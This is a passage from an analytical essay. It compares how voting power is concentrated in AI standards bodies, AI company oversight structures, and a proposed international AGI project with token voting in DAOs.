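Maintainers, rather than the AAIF's board, decide what goes into MCP. Two lead maintainers hold their posts for life and have final authority over the protocol, and six core maintainers make technical decisions. Anyone can contribute, and regular contributors can earn lower ranks, but joining the leadership requires an invitation. Every current leader works for one of the eight Platinum companies.

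The AAIF's members cannot remove a lead maintainer by vote, according to Bucknall and colleagues. PyTorch also has permanent leadership, but its lead maintainer can be removed by either a large majority of its core maintainers or four fifths of the PyTorch Foundation's board. Active contributors to Kubernetes, a CNCF project, elect its seven-member steering committee for two-year terms.

The same people also hold positions in several MCP and AAIF bodies. A lead maintainer of MCP chairs the AAIF's technical committee, and a core maintainer is co-chair. Another core maintainer sits on both the technical committee and the governing board. Counting seats therefore understates concentration, because it treats these bodies as separate. It also leaves out the lead maintainers' authority, which doesn't come from votes. Even if a reform gave Silver members ten board seats, the two lead maintainers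 would still control the protocol.

### The case for a small group in charge

Bucknall and colleagues conclude that these rules together centralize authority in a few companies and their employees. Other members and users have few ways to hold them to account, whereas the IETF, which develops internet standards, lets randomly selected contributors appoint many of its leaders. The researchers warn that MCP's leaders could steer it toward their employers' products, block features that help competitors or refuse security measures that their employers dislike. They do not claim that anyone has done this, so the paper demonstrates capacity rather than capture, in the terms used for Compound.

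One reply is that a new protocol needs a few people with a consistent plan. According to MCP's governance rules, the group of core maintainers is deliberately small to keep a "coherent technical vision". Companies that adopt a standard want it to work the same way everywhere, and a board of 305 equal members could be slow to agree. The founders might also have refused to donate their projects if newcomers could immediately outvote them.

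Nalley offers MCP Apps, an extension that lets tools display interactive charts and forms inside a conversation, as evidence that the arrangement works. OpenAI and Anthropic developed it together, and ChatGPT and Claude both support it. He credits the AAIF's neutral governance with making this cooperation possible. The rivals did agree on a standard, but the extension appeared only seven weeks after the AAIF's launch and built on earlier work. OpenAI had also adopted MCP in March 2025, when Anthropic still controlled it, so the two companies could cooperate before the AAIF existed.

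The argument for coherence is also strongest while the protocol is new, but only one of the special arrangements, the startup period, has an end date. Only the two lead maintainers can propose changes to MCP's governance, so a reform that would reduce their power can't be considered unless one of them proposes it.

A second reply, which Bucknall and colleagues raise, is that central control could help with security. Leaders with enough authority can require a protection that each company would put off if left alone. A small group can also act quickly, as changes to MCP's system for authorizing access show. The first version, released in March 2025, relied on a registration method that many developers implemented badly. A study that Bucknall and colleagues cite found flaws in this method on 96.6 percent of the servers it tested. By November, the specification had moved to another method, though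 it kept the old one so that existing software would still work.

The same authority can also block a fix. In April 2026, OX Security reported that MCP's official software runs some startup commands without checking them, so someone who can alter a program's settings could use it to run harmful code. One proposed fix was to start only servers with a verified description. Anthropic replied that MCP relies on those settings being trustworthy and that developers of the programs using it must protect them. The proposed fix would have stopped every existing server of this type from starting until its developer made changes, so a more representative body might have rejected it too. Still, central control doesn't improve security unless the people in charge think the particular protection is worth the disruption.

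Members without board votes can try to persuade those who have them. *A Stronger Voice* (Pineda, 2026), a post on the AAIF's website, encourages members to chair working groups, serve on committees, write for the AAIF's blog and bring ideas to its office hours. A small company with a good idea may well have more influence this way than it would with a tiny fraction of a vote, but only as long as the board and maintainers are willing to listen.

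### Whether unhappy users could leave

Anyone who dislikes how MCP is run can copy its code and start a competing version, called a fork. Supporters of open-source projects often see this as the ultimate protection, because leaders who ignore their users could lose them. If leaving were easy, it wouldn't matter much who held the board seats.

Leaving the Model Context Protocol (MCP) was easier when few people used it, because a protocol becomes more useful as more programs support it. By February 2026, MCP had more than 70,000 potential servers, which are programs that offer tools to agents, and it now supports more than 170,000 tools. If a tenth of those servers switched to an incompatible fork, the fork's users would lose access to the other 63,000.

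A fork could avoid this at first by staying compatible with MCP, which makes the threat more credible than it appears from the numbers alone. Developers could also support both versions. But a fork is meant to change something, and each incompatible change would give developers more work and cut the fork off from more of MCP's tools. MCP would therefore be easiest to fork over a small change that few people care about.

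The early internet shows how hard it is to replace a protocol that people already use. In the 1980s, the European Community, national telephone authorities and companies such as IBM supported OSI, a rival to the internet's basic protocols. By the early 1990s, many of the OSI committees were coordinating by email sent over the protocols they wanted to replace. OSI also had other problems, including its complexity, so its failure doesn't prove that a simpler fork of MCP would fail.

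A fork would also need support from popular AI products. Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft control Claude, ChatGPT and Visual Studio Code, which all supported MCP Apps soon after its release. A tool maker who switched to a fork would lose those products' users unless the companies switched too. All three companies could credibly threaten to leave, but they need that threat least because their Platinum seats already give them votes. A Silver member can also copy the code but would have trouble persuading others to use its fork.

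Other protocols are only partial alternatives to MCP. Agent2Agent handles communication between agents rather than their access to tools, so it doesn't replace MCP. It also joined the AAIF in August 2026, so a company that moved some of its work from MCP to Agent2Agent would remain under the same foundation.

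## Votes held by countries, participants and trustees

Unlike the AAIF, many of the bodies that shape AI don't charge for votes. Some give each country one vote, one avoids formal votes, and others leave decisions to a few trustees or experts. Most don't let anyone buy extra votes or collect other people's, so they lack two causes of concentrated power in DAOs. But someone still has to draft the texts, choose the voters and decide when the rules can change.

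### One vote per country in SC 42

SC 42 is the joint AI committee of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). It works on standards for risk management, data quality, the testing of AI systems and other subjects. Its members are national standards organizations, such as ANSI in the United States, and each country has one vote.

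ISO (2026) set October 5, 2026 as the date when new common rules would replace the separate ones for joint committees. Under the new rules, a final draft needs at least two thirds of the votes from participating members, the countries that have committed to active work (ISO/IEC, 2026). It also fails if more than a quarter of all votes, including those of countries that aren't participating members, are against it.

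Suppose 30 participating members and 10 other countries vote on a draft. It passes with up to 10 votes against, from either group, and fails with 11. If only the 30 participating members vote, eight can block it. Blocking a standard therefore takes far fewer votes than passing one, but it still takes a sizable group of countries.

The rules forbid proxy voting, so no country can collect its allies' votes. They also discourage low turnout. A participating member that misses a ballot gets a reminder, and it becomes an observer if it doesn't respond satisfactorily within four weeks. A member can meet its duty to vote by abstaining, but the count excludes abstentions and votes against a draft that come without technical comments. To oppose a draft effectively, a country therefore needs people who understand it, and countries with a large AI industry can find them more easily.

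### Who writes the text before countries vote

In the final ballot, countries accept or reject the whole text and can't make a yes vote conditional on changes. A country that dislikes one clause must either accept it or oppose the standard. Those who settle the wording earlier have influence that the vote count doesn't measure.

Working groups of experts write the drafts. Participating countries appoint most of these experts, who then act in a personal capacity. Outside organizations can also appoint experts but cannot vote on the final draft. ISO lists 26 such organizations in SC 42, including Consumers International, the European Commission and the industry group MLCommons.

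A working group decides by consensus, and the committee's leaders judge whether the committee has reached consensus. They also judge whether an objection comes from an interest important enough to count as "sustained opposition". If it does, they must try in good faith to resolve the objection, but they can go ahead if they fail. Opponents can appeal.

This gives the chair considerable power without a vote. The country that runs a committee's secretariat nominates the chair, and SC 42's parent committee, ISO/IEC JTC 1, must approve the choice by a two-thirds majority. The United States runs the secretariat, and the chair, Wael Diab, is also American. JTC 1 appointed Diab when it set up SC 42 in 2017, and the current term runs until the end of 2027 (ISO/IEC JTC 1, 2024). That is about ten years. The new rules allow nine in total, but the appointment predates them. The rules now encourage secretariats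 to consider chairs from other countries. They also require chairs to set aside their national position, which is hard to enforce.

Other posts are spread across more countries. In November 2024, ten people from nine countries led SC 42's working groups or its side of joint groups. In October 2020, SC 42 reappointed nine editors from six countries for eleven documents. British editors handled four of the documents, and none of the editors was American. None of these leaders or editors came from Africa or Latin America, although a South African led one joint group on behalf of another committee.

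Money affects who can take part in these bodies, even though it can't buy a vote. A country needs staff and funds to run a secretariat, and experts need an employer or a government to pay for their time.

### How population counts in European AI standards

Companies can follow standards to show that they comply with the EU AI Act, so these standards matter more than voluntary documents normally do. A joint committee, JTC 21, writes them for the European Committee for Standardization (CEN) and its electrotechnical counterpart, CENELEC. Each has 34 national members, and both give larger countries more weight in votes.

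The current rules, from CEN-CENELEC (2026), set two thresholds in each organization. At CEN, at least 55 percent of the countries voting must approve a standard, and they must together have at least 65 percent of the voting countries' population. CENELEC requires a simple majority of countries and 71 percent of weighted votes, using a fixed list of weights that favors small countries more than CEN's rule does. Whichever organization leads work on a standard applies its own formula. The committee JTC 21 has some control over which formula applies, because it can move a standard to the other organization by simple majority if it thinks the content calls for it.

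CEN-CENELEC counts votes twice on standards that the European Commission has requested, including those for the AI Act. Its *Voting policy* describes one count of all members and another of the 29 from the European Economic Area (EEA), which here means the EU countries, Norway and Iceland. If the 29 approve a standard, it passes even if the other five members oppose it. If the 29 reject it but the full membership approves it, the members' representatives discuss it. If the representatives can't agree, the 29 have the final say.

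An EU law that has applied since July 2023 reserves decisions on AI Act standards for the EEA members (CEN-CENELEC, 2023). The United Kingdom, Türkiye, Switzerland, Serbia and North Macedonia can therefore vote on these standards and force a discussion, but they can't decide the result. These five countries have 27 percent of the population of all members.

The table assumes that all 29 EEA members vote.

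| | CEN | CENELEC |
|---|---|---|
| Countries needed to approve | 16 | 15 |
| Second threshold | 65% of population | 71% of weighted votes |
| Germany's share of the weight | 18.3% | 8.7% |
| Malta's share of the weight | 0.13% | 0.9% |
| HHI of the weights | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Fewest countries that can block | 3 | 4 |

Both sets of weights are far less concentrated than delegated votes in the median DAO, which have an HHI of 0.25. But large countries still have considerable blocking power. Under CEN's rule, countries can block a standard if together they have more than 35 percent of the population. Germany and France have a third between them, and Austria's support would put them over the threshold.

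CEN protects small countries by counting how many countries support a standard. The 14 smallest EEA members have only 9.5 percent of the population, but they could block a standard because the other 15 fall short of the required 55 percent of countries. Small holders in a DAO have no comparable protection, because they can't block a proposal through their numbers alone.

Turnout changes the balance of power, as it does in DAOs, because CEN doesn't count the population of countries that abstain. If Spain abstained and everyone else voted, Germany and France could block a standard without Austria. But no country can increase its weight by paying more. CEN takes its population figures from the World Bank, and each member can cast only one vote.

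### Companies in the national committees

Companies can influence these votes through the national organizations, which run their own committees on AI and send experts to JTC 21. JTC 21's May 2025 meeting in Norway involved more than 300 experts from 24 countries and over 1,000 specialists from national committees, according to CADE's *European experts convene in Stavanger to harmonise AI standards*.

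Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, identified 143 members of JTC 21 in *Bias Baked In* (2025). Of these, 55 percent worked for companies or consultancies and 9 percent represented civil society. The European Ombudsman has since dealt with a complaint from an organization that had questioned the Commission about the committee's transparency and range of experts.

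CEN and CENELEC describe their standards as inclusive. They address worries about corporate influence mainly through rules that require national members to take all affected interests into account. Trade unions, consumer groups and small businesses can also send observers through European partner organizations. These safeguards depend on the national organizations applying them, and groups with few staff may still be unable to attend.

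The count includes fewer than half as many people as took part in May, so the proportions may have changed. It also counts participants without showing who wins arguments or casts a country's vote. Companies that build AI have knowledge that the drafters need, and some corporate experts work for small firms whose interests differ from those of large developers.

Still, a company can gain influence in several countries at once. A multinational with offices in ten countries could seek a place on ten national committees, while a local charity would have access to only one. Each country would cast its own vote, so the records would show ten independent voters. This resembles splitting tokens across several wallets, except that the company would have to persuade the other members of each committee.

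### The drafting shortcut of October 2025

Countries normally vote twice on a European standard. In the first vote, called the enquiry, they also comment on the draft. The committee then deals with the comments, and countries hold a formal vote on the final text.

JTC 21 was running late, so in October 2025 the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC asked it to have a small group of "already-active experts" finish six of the most delayed drafts, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). The aim was to have the standards available by the last quarter of 2026. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reports that the boards also allowed publication after a positive enquiry without the formal vote. A few weeks earlier, they had postponed new AI proposals unrelated to the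 Commission's request.

CMS's *Speed vs Safety* (2025) reports that several committee members warned that the small group could undermine consensus. CEN and CENELEC called the measures "exceptional" in a statement, according to MLex's *AI standards diversion consensus is ‘exceptional,’ EU standard-setters say* (2025). Their case for speed has some merit, because companies can't use a standard to show compliance until it exists.

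The shortcut moved influence toward the people chosen to finish the text, although it gave nobody extra votes and countries could still reject a draft at the enquiry. Choosing experts who were already active also favored those with experience. According to a Council of the EU document, many of the experts who had joined JTC 21 were new to standards drafting. These newcomers were probably less likely to be chosen.

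Skipping the formal vote matters most if the text changes after the enquiry, because countries would then have approved a different version from the one published. The ordinary rules allow this only if the committee accepts no technical changes. ETUC mentions no such condition for the AI standards, though one may apply. CEN's *Improving the EN Development Process* makes direct publication the default for European standards in general, but keeps the formal vote for drafts with technical changes. With that condition, the reform saves time and countries still get to vote on the final wording.

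### Votes that grow with turnover at ETSI

The European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI), one of SC 42's partner organizations, comes closer to stake-weighted voting. Companies can join directly, and ETSI places each one in a class according to its annual turnover from electronic communications. Each class has its own fee and voting weight. Members in the lowest class have a weight of three, according to ETSI's *Contribution classes*. For this, a university pays 2,100 euros a year and a very small company pays 3,150 euros.

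Large companies therefore pay more and have more votes, as large token holders do in a DAO. But a company can't choose a higher class, because class depends on turnover. To get more votes, it would have to grow or buy another business, which is much harder than buying tokens the day before a vote. Small members also get a minimum weight, so a university has more than a negligible share of the votes, unlike a small token holder.

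ETSI counts national votes as well. The table of contents of its 2022 rules, ETSI (2022), lists separate scales for national delegations and individual members. Under the current edition, ETSI (2026), the heads of national delegations adopt the statutes and rules of procedure. Large companies can outweigh small ones in a vote of individual members, but that alone doesn't let them rewrite the rules in their favor. In many DAOs, by contrast, holders use the same tokens to vote on ordinary proposals and on changes to the voting system.

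### The IETF's random draw

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops the internet's basic protocols, has no members and doesn't decide by formal vote. Anyone can join a working group. Its chair decides whether there is rough consensus, often after asking participants to hum for or against a proposal, and must make sure the group has addressed objections. Without a membership list, a vote would favor whoever sent the most people, just as a vote among anonymous blockchain accounts would favor whoever created the most accounts.

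The IETF, which avoids votes, fills many of its top posts through a nominating committee of ten randomly drawn contributors who serve for a year, as Bucknall and colleagues describe. These posts include seats on the board that sets long-term technical direction and on the group that gives standards their final approval. People can qualify for the draw in several ways, including by attending three of the last five IETF meetings.

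If a company employed a fifth of the people in the draw, it could expect to get two of the ten places, and its chance of getting six or more would be about 0.6 percent. RFC 8713, the IETF's procedure for the committee, rules that out by limiting each employer to two places. If the places were filled by election instead, the same company might gain far more influence by getting its staff to vote together.

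Participants can also remove leaders. Twenty people who meet the same attendance requirement can petition for a recall committee, which is drawn in the same way and can dismiss a leader by a three-quarters majority. The lead maintainers of MCP, by comparison, hold their posts for life.

A random draw can't make everyone's influence equal. A company that pays more employees to attend puts more names in the draw, until the limit applies. The committee can also appoint only people willing to serve, and those with an employer's support can spend the time more easily. Critics have accused the IETF of corporate capture because companies can pay people to take part "as individuals". Others say its confrontational style discourages nonprofit organizations.

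Drafting is concentrated too. Between 2010 and 2019, the most influential 10 percent of contributors wrote 32 to 42 percent of the drafts, according to research that Bucknall and colleagues cite. The other contributors still wrote most of the drafts, and a draft needs a working group's consensus to advance, so these figures show unequal participation more clearly than unequal control. They also don't show how much of the inequality came from employers' money rather than experience or skill.

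### Who appoints the people overseeing AI companies

Oversight bodies for AI companies are much smaller than standards committees, so who chooses each member matters more. The table covers three bodies at Anthropic and OpenAI, and one public panel.

| Body | Who chooses and can replace its members | What it can stop |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | The trustees themselves | Nothing directly, but it elects most of the company's board |
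| OpenAI Foundation's board | The board itself | It can replace any director of the company |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | The Foundation's board | The release of a model |
| EU scientific panel on AI | The European Commission | Nothing, but it can raise an alert |

Nobody can buy a seat on these bodies or gather votes in them through liquid delegation. But two of them choose their own members, so a like-minded group could keep choosing people who share its direction. Members of those two bodies don't need outside support to stay, unlike a DAO's super-voter, who depends on delegators who can leave.

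### Anthropic's trustees and founders

Anthropic created its trust to give people without a financial interest a say in how the company is run. In *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), the company explained that trustees serve one-year terms and elect their successors. The trust also has a right to advance notice of some major decisions, but not a right to veto them. It can't block a model directly, so it has to rely on the directors it elects.

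Anthropic's filing to go public in October 2026 showed that its seven co-founders have more direct control than the trust. Fortune described the arrangement that month in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk...*. Trustees may not hold company stock directly, and the trust elects a majority of the board. On almost all other matters, a single share carries 50.1 percent of the vote, and the co-founders hold that share through a company of their own.

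An investor who bought every other share would therefore have 49.9 percent of the vote on those matters and would lose whenever the founders' share was voted against them. Unlike in a DAO, an investor cannot buy enough votes to outvote the founders, which protects the company from a hostile buyer and also protects the founders from unhappy shareholders.

Their votes also don't depend on how much of the company they own. Each founder has pledged to give away 80 percent of their equity, which they can do without losing the 50.1 percent. If the seven owned a tenth of the company, a decision that reduced its value by $10 billion would cost them $1 billion before the gifts and $200 million afterward. In the model by Han and colleagues, a large owner's losses discourage harmful decisions, so the gifts would weaken that restraint. But smaller losses could also make it easier for the founders to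 put safety ahead of profit, a kind of decision the model doesn't consider.

The founders' control ends if the number of founders in the holding company stays below three for 90 days. Until then, the share keeps its full weight when a founder leaves, so power that seven people now hold together could become concentrated in three without any purchase or delegation.

The trust's power has no end date, but the trust can be amended. In 2023, Anthropic wrote that a large enough supermajority of stockholders could change it without the trustees' consent. If a similar rule applies now and the founders' share counts toward the supermajority, nobody could change the trust against the founders' wishes. With a two-thirds threshold, the founders would need about a third of the other votes to change it themselves. The trustees' independence would then depend partly on the founders choosing not to use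 their voting power this way.

Neither the trust's elections nor the founders' vote gives the public a say in how Claude, Anthropic's AI model, should behave. Anthropic sets this out in a 79-page "constitution", published in January 2026. Abiri (*Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, 2026) objects that the company alone decides what the document contains, although people in dozens of countries use the model. Anthropic also decides where the document applies, and some specialized models, including ones for the US military, may follow different rules.

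Anthropic had tested an alternative in 2023, when it worked with the Collective Intelligence Project to gather principles from about a thousand Americans chosen to reflect the population. Roughly half of the resulting text overlapped with Anthropic's own. A model trained on the public's text showed less bias on nine social dimensions than one trained on Anthropic's, and performed equally well on language and reasoning tasks. Abiri points out that the 2026 constitution doesn't mention the experiment.

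The half that didn't overlap didn't necessarily conflict with Anthropic's version, so this is weak evidence that the public wanted something very different. Abiri's stronger point is that a thousand people could propose principles, but Anthropic decided whether to use them. An equal vote gives participants little power if someone else controls the final text.

### OpenAI's foundation and its safety committee

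The OpenAI Foundation is a nonprofit that controls the company behind ChatGPT. After a restructuring in October 2025, it owned about 26 percent of the company but could appoint all of its directors and replace them at any time, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. Investors who buy more shares get a larger claim on profits but no right to choose the board.

This separation was limited at the time of the restructuring, when nearly all of the Foundation's directors also sat on the company's board. They could dismiss the company's directors, but that would mostly have meant dismissing themselves. Counting the two boards separately would make control look more dispersed than it was, as would counting the AAIF's overlapping committees separately.

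The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require safety measures, up to halting a model's release, even if the company's own risk thresholds allow the release, according to the Delaware attorney general's October 2025 statement on the restructuring. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, cannot sit on the company's board but can attend its meetings. Anthropic's trust has no comparable right to stop a release, although its directors might achieve the same result.

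The committee's weak point is that the Foundation's board chooses its members, so a board that disliked a decision could change the membership before the next one. The committee also relies on OpenAI's staff for much of what it knows about a model, so it may learn of a danger too late to use its right to stop a release.

### A public panel without a veto

The EU's scientific panel is more independent of the companies it monitors. The AI Act (2024) requires the panel's experts to be independent of AI developers and forbids them to take instructions from anyone. The Commission selects up to 60 experts for renewable two-year terms. Companies cannot appoint any of them, and the experts have no way to accumulate delegated votes.

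If the panel suspects that a general-purpose AI model poses a concrete risk across the EU, it can send an alert to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises such models. The Commission then decides whether to investigate. The panel can't order a developer to withdraw a model or hand over documents. It can ask the Commission to request information for it, but the Commission can refuse.

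The Commission therefore largely controls the panel, because it chooses the experts, influences what they can find out and decides whether to act on their warnings. Unlike a company's board, it answers to an elected parliament and to the courts. To reduce the Commission's control, the experts would need their own right to information, or a rule that obliged the Commission to respond to an alert. Giving them more votes, or making their votes more equal, wouldn't reduce it.

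## How stakes differ from seats, and which limits work on each

Anyone with enough money can buy a larger stake, such as more UNI, but not a seat, such as Germany's vote at CEN. Stakes and seats also differ in whether holders can pass them on, hide them, or recover their value when they leave. These differences affect how power becomes concentrated and which limits on it can work.

### A token and a seat compared

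The table compares a typical DAO token with a board seat at the PyTorch Foundation. The token entries draw on the 48 DAOs that Pahari and colleagues studied, and the seat entries draw on the foundation's January 2026 charter.

| | DAO token | PyTorch Foundation seat | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Getting a vote | Buy or earn tokens | Pay for Platinum membership, or be the board's choice from a lower tier's nominees | Money matters in both |
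| Adding votes | As many as the holder can afford | One seat per Platinum member | Seats prevent unequal holdings |
| Selling | At any time, unless staked | Only with nearly the whole business | Seats prevent purchases for a single decision |
| Delegating | To anyone, and revocable | Only to a stand-in, if the board allows it | Seats prevent super-voters |
| Splitting | Over any number of accounts | Not possible | Large token holders can look like many small ones |
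| Identity | Often unknown | Public | Limits are easier to enforce on seats |
| Leaving | Sell the tokens | Give ten business days' notice, with no refund | A sale passes the votes to the buyer, while a resignation ends them |

Seats also give intermediaries little opportunity to gather votes. Convex gathers them by offering depositors a return they keep after giving up their votes, but a board seat pays no return. Seats don't solve low turnout, however.

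When unhappy token holders leave a DAO by selling to the holder they disagree with, the sale benefits the seller but increases the buyer's power. Suppose the holders of 42, 20, 15, 12 and 11 percent disagree about a DAO's future, and the one with 12 percent gives up. If the largest holder buys those tokens, that holder has 54 percent and control. If the tokens disappeared instead, the largest holder would have 48 percent and still need an ally. When a company resigns from a nine-seat board, each remaining member's share rises only from 11 to 12.5 percent.

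Buying another member doesn't add a seat at the PyTorch Foundation either, because under its charter a company and its majority-owned subsidiaries count as one member. If one Platinum member bought another, the two would share one seat.

Owners can also lose influence without selling if a DAO creates new tokens. Of the 48 DAOs, 30 have no overall limit on the number of tokens, and 19 of these have no yearly limit either. A majority could in principle issue tokens to its allies. A board can similarly dilute votes by adding seats, but at the PyTorch Foundation this requires the approval of two thirds of the board and of the Linux Foundation, which would not gain a seat.

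### If the AAIF's votes followed its fees

Tying votes to money, as DAOs do, would make the AAIF's votes far less concentrated than they are now.

The earlier examples with 30 Gold members understate how many companies share the single Gold seat. The Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF, 2025) listed 18 Gold and 23 Silver members at its launch. It announced 18 more Gold and 79 more Silver members in February 2026, and the AAIF (2026) reported another 4 Gold and 27 Silver in May. The Linux Foundation's *Agentic AI Foundation Welcomes 57 New Members* (2026) adds 3 Gold and 33 Silver in August, and the AAIF announced 7 Gold and 33 Silver in October. If nobody left or changed tier, these add up to 50 Gold and 195 Silver members. With the 8 Platinum and 51 Associate members, the total is 304, one fewer than the AAIF reports.

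At the prices for existing Linux Foundation members, Platinum members together pay $2.8 million and Gold members $10 million. Each Silver member pays between $5,000 and $75,000, depending on its number of employees, so the table shows both extremes.

| How votes are divided | Platinum | Gold | Silver | Members needed for a majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual board, one vote per seat | 89% | 11% | 0% | 5 |
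| By fee, if every Silver member pays $5,000 | 20% | 73% | 7% | 29 |
| By fee, if every Silver member pays $75,000 | 10% | 36% | 53% | 71 |

The true figures are probably closer to the second row than the third, because many Silver members are startups, although Dell, SoftBank and Uber are also Silver members. The second row's HHI is 0.016, compared with 0.11 for the actual board. The eight founders would lose their majority and need at least 21 Gold members to form one.

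Voting by fee would spread power at the AAIF across about sixty well-funded companies, whereas eight members control the current board. It would still be a plutocracy, since a Platinum member would have 70 times as many votes as the smallest Silver member, and Associate members such as Stanford and Consumer Reports would have none. But the limit on top-tier seats concentrates votes more than the fees do, so it can be misleading to call a body undemocratic because money buys votes.

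### When one company can outbid the rest

Votes by fee would be dispersed only because the AAIF sets fixed fees. No member can pay more than the Platinum fee, so none could have more than 2.5 percent of the votes. If each dollar instead bought one vote and members could pay without limit, one Platinum company could get a majority by paying slightly more than all the other members combined. Those members would pay $13.4 million in total if every Silver member paid $5,000, so the company would need to pay about 38 times its current fee. For Google or Microsoft, that would be a small price for control of the body behind a widely used AI protocol.

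Competitors could respond by paying more, which would increase the AAIF's budget but leave the decision to the two or three richest members. This is close to what happens in a DAO, where only the rising price of tokens stops a rich buyer.

In some ways, fees without a limit would be worse than tokens. Someone who buys half of a DAO's tokens loses money if the DAO does badly, which discourages harmful decisions in the model by Han and colleagues. A fee buys nothing that can fall in value, so the company would lose no investment by damaging a shared protocol to help its own product. The one advantage of fees is that the company would have to pay $13.4 million every year, while a token buyer pays once and can later sell.

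A consortium that wants votes to reflect contributions therefore needs to limit how much any member can contribute in exchange for votes. It doesn't also need to limit how many members can reach that maximum, though the AAIF does so.

### Intelsat and the American majority

Intelsat, the international consortium that set up the first global satellite communications system, combined features of stakes and seats. Its members were countries, but each country's voting weight grew with its use of the system. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes this history and suggests applying lessons from it to a joint project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match the most capable people at nearly all economically relevant mental work.

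Under Intelsat's interim agreements of 1964, members invested capital, paid for the service and received returns on their investment. The United States had 60.1 percent of the votes. Intelsat initially estimated each country's use from its international telephone traffic, but also counted domestic calls over more than 2,000 kilometers. This helped the United States, which had domestic traffic with Hawaii, Guam and Puerto Rico.

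New members together could hold at most 17 percent of the votes, and the founders' shares shrank proportionally as new members joined. According to Forethought, the US share could never fall below 50.5 percent. But a 60.1 percent share reduced by 17 percent is 49.9 percent, so one of the figures may be slightly off, unless the agreements guaranteed the minimum separately.

US allies had some protection on 14 kinds of important decisions, which required the US vote plus another 12.5 percent. Canada, Japan and Australia together had only 8.5 percent, so the United States needed at least one European country. For decisions on satellites, budgets, contracts and launches, the requirement dropped to 8.5 percent if members hadn't agreed within 60 days, so the European members could delay these decisions but not block them. The other countries could never pass anything without the United States because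 together they had less than half of the votes.

Members made most decisions unanimously, but the voting rules could still have mattered because countries may have dropped proposals they expected the United States to reject. Forethought doesn't treat the unanimity as proof that the rules were unimportant.

The United States lost its majority in 1973, when permanent agreements capped its share at 40 percent, however much it used the system. The agreements also created an assembly where each country had one vote, while voting weight in other bodies still depended on use. The Americans had expected to lose influence, having promised in 1964 to renegotiate in exchange for quick and favorable terms.

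The cap was possible because Intelsat knew who its members were, so the United States couldn't register as three countries to get around it. But a member capped at 40 percent still has a lot of power when the other votes are scattered. The delegate with 42 percent is in that position and is decisive in 14 of 16 combinations.

### The proposal for an Intelsat for AGI

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) uses this history to draft a treaty. Its author calls it a work in progress and expects many details to be wrong. The founding members would be the United States and eight allies, including the United Kingdom, Japan and the Netherlands. The United States would get 52 percent of the equity, and the other founders would share 15 percent. Another 10 percent would go to countries that agree not to train the most advanced models themselves, and other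 members could buy the remaining 23 percent in stages. Companies could own equity but not vote.

Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions, such as setting a model's basic goals or releasing its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founding members.

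The second of these requirements protects the allies better. If companies bought the whole 23 percent and only countries' equity counted, the US share of the votes would rise from 52 to 68 percent, enough to meet the two-thirds threshold alone. But the United States would still need five of the eight other founders. Any four of those eight could block a major decision, though on average each would own less than 2 percent of the equity. CEN counts both population and countries for a similar reason.

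Votes would matter little if the United States could take over the project's computers, half of which would be on its territory. The proposal therefore gives every founding government a switch to shut down the data centers. If technically possible, it would also split the encrypted model weights among the founders, so that using them would require two thirds of the founders to cooperate.

Like Intelsat, the project would start with an interim agreement. Permanent terms would follow by 2045 or within five years of AGI, whichever came sooner. The United States honored a similar promise in the 1970s, but it still wanted other countries to use its satellites. A country that controlled AGI might need its allies much less by the time renegotiation began. However, Forethought points out that the United States depends more on its allies for AGI than it did for satellites. The allies could use that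 to demand a lower American share at the start, when their bargaining position is probably strongest.

### Why limits on large holders require identities

If each token carries one vote, a holder gains nothing by splitting tokens across several accounts. If a rule gives large holders fewer votes per token, they can gain votes by splitting. For example, with a cap of 10 votes per account, the owner of 100 tokens gets 10 votes by keeping them in one account and 100 by dividing them equally among ten.

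The same is true of quadratic rules, under which x tokens are worth √x votes. Spread over n accounts, they are worth:

n × √(x / n) = √(n × x)

Splitting a stake across four accounts doubles the owner's votes, and splitting it across a hundred multiplies them by ten. People who don't split their stakes have less influence than under the simple rule. A limit meant to help small holders can therefore hurt them if nobody checks who owns the accounts.

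DAOs can check identities, but many owners may refuse or not bother, as the very low registration at Goldfinch suggests. A consortium already knows which company signed each membership agreement, so it can apply these limits much more easily.

### Caps on delegated votes

A cap limits how many votes any delegate can cast. Suppose a body caps each of the five delegates at 20 percent of all votes and doesn't count the excess. The largest delegate's share falls from 42 percent of all votes to 26 percent of those still counted. Her Banzhaf index falls further, from 64 to 29 percent, because the delegate with 20 percent now has as many votes as she does.

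This calculation assumes that the people behind the excess votes do nothing, but they could cast their own ballots and copy hers. She would then control 42 percent again, while the records would show her with 20 percent and list her followers as independent voters. *The Fluid Mechanics of Liquid Democracy* credits this objection to Behrens and colleagues, and concludes that caps would make delegation less visible without reducing the power of super-voters.

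The objection is strong but probably goes too far. Copying a ballot takes effort each time, and many people delegate to avoid that effort. In the Pirate Party, the typical delegator voted on about 1 percent of issues. If most followers were that inactive, a cap would reduce a super-voter's power but leave some votes unused. Where software can vote automatically, as on a blockchain, copying takes almost no effort and the objection holds. Keeping ballots secret until the vote closes would stop people from copying them directly, but a delegate could still announce her choice in advance.

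A better-designed cap would pass excess votes to another delegate whom the voter trusts. This can be hard because a voter may also be passing on votes received from others. Suppose Ida has three votes, her own and two from followers, and trusts both Al and Bo, who have one vote each. With a cap of three, she can't give all her votes to either, because that delegate would then have four. If she can split them evenly, Al and Bo each end up with two and a half, which is within the cap.

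In *On Parameterized Complexity of Liquid Democracy*, Dey, Maiti and Sharma (2020) study the general version of this problem, in which voters name several acceptable delegates and the system must choose one for each voter so that nobody exceeds the cap. They prove that deciding whether this is possible is NP-complete, even with only three final delegates or a cap of three votes, so no known method solves every large case quickly. If votes can be split, standard optimization methods solve the problem efficiently.

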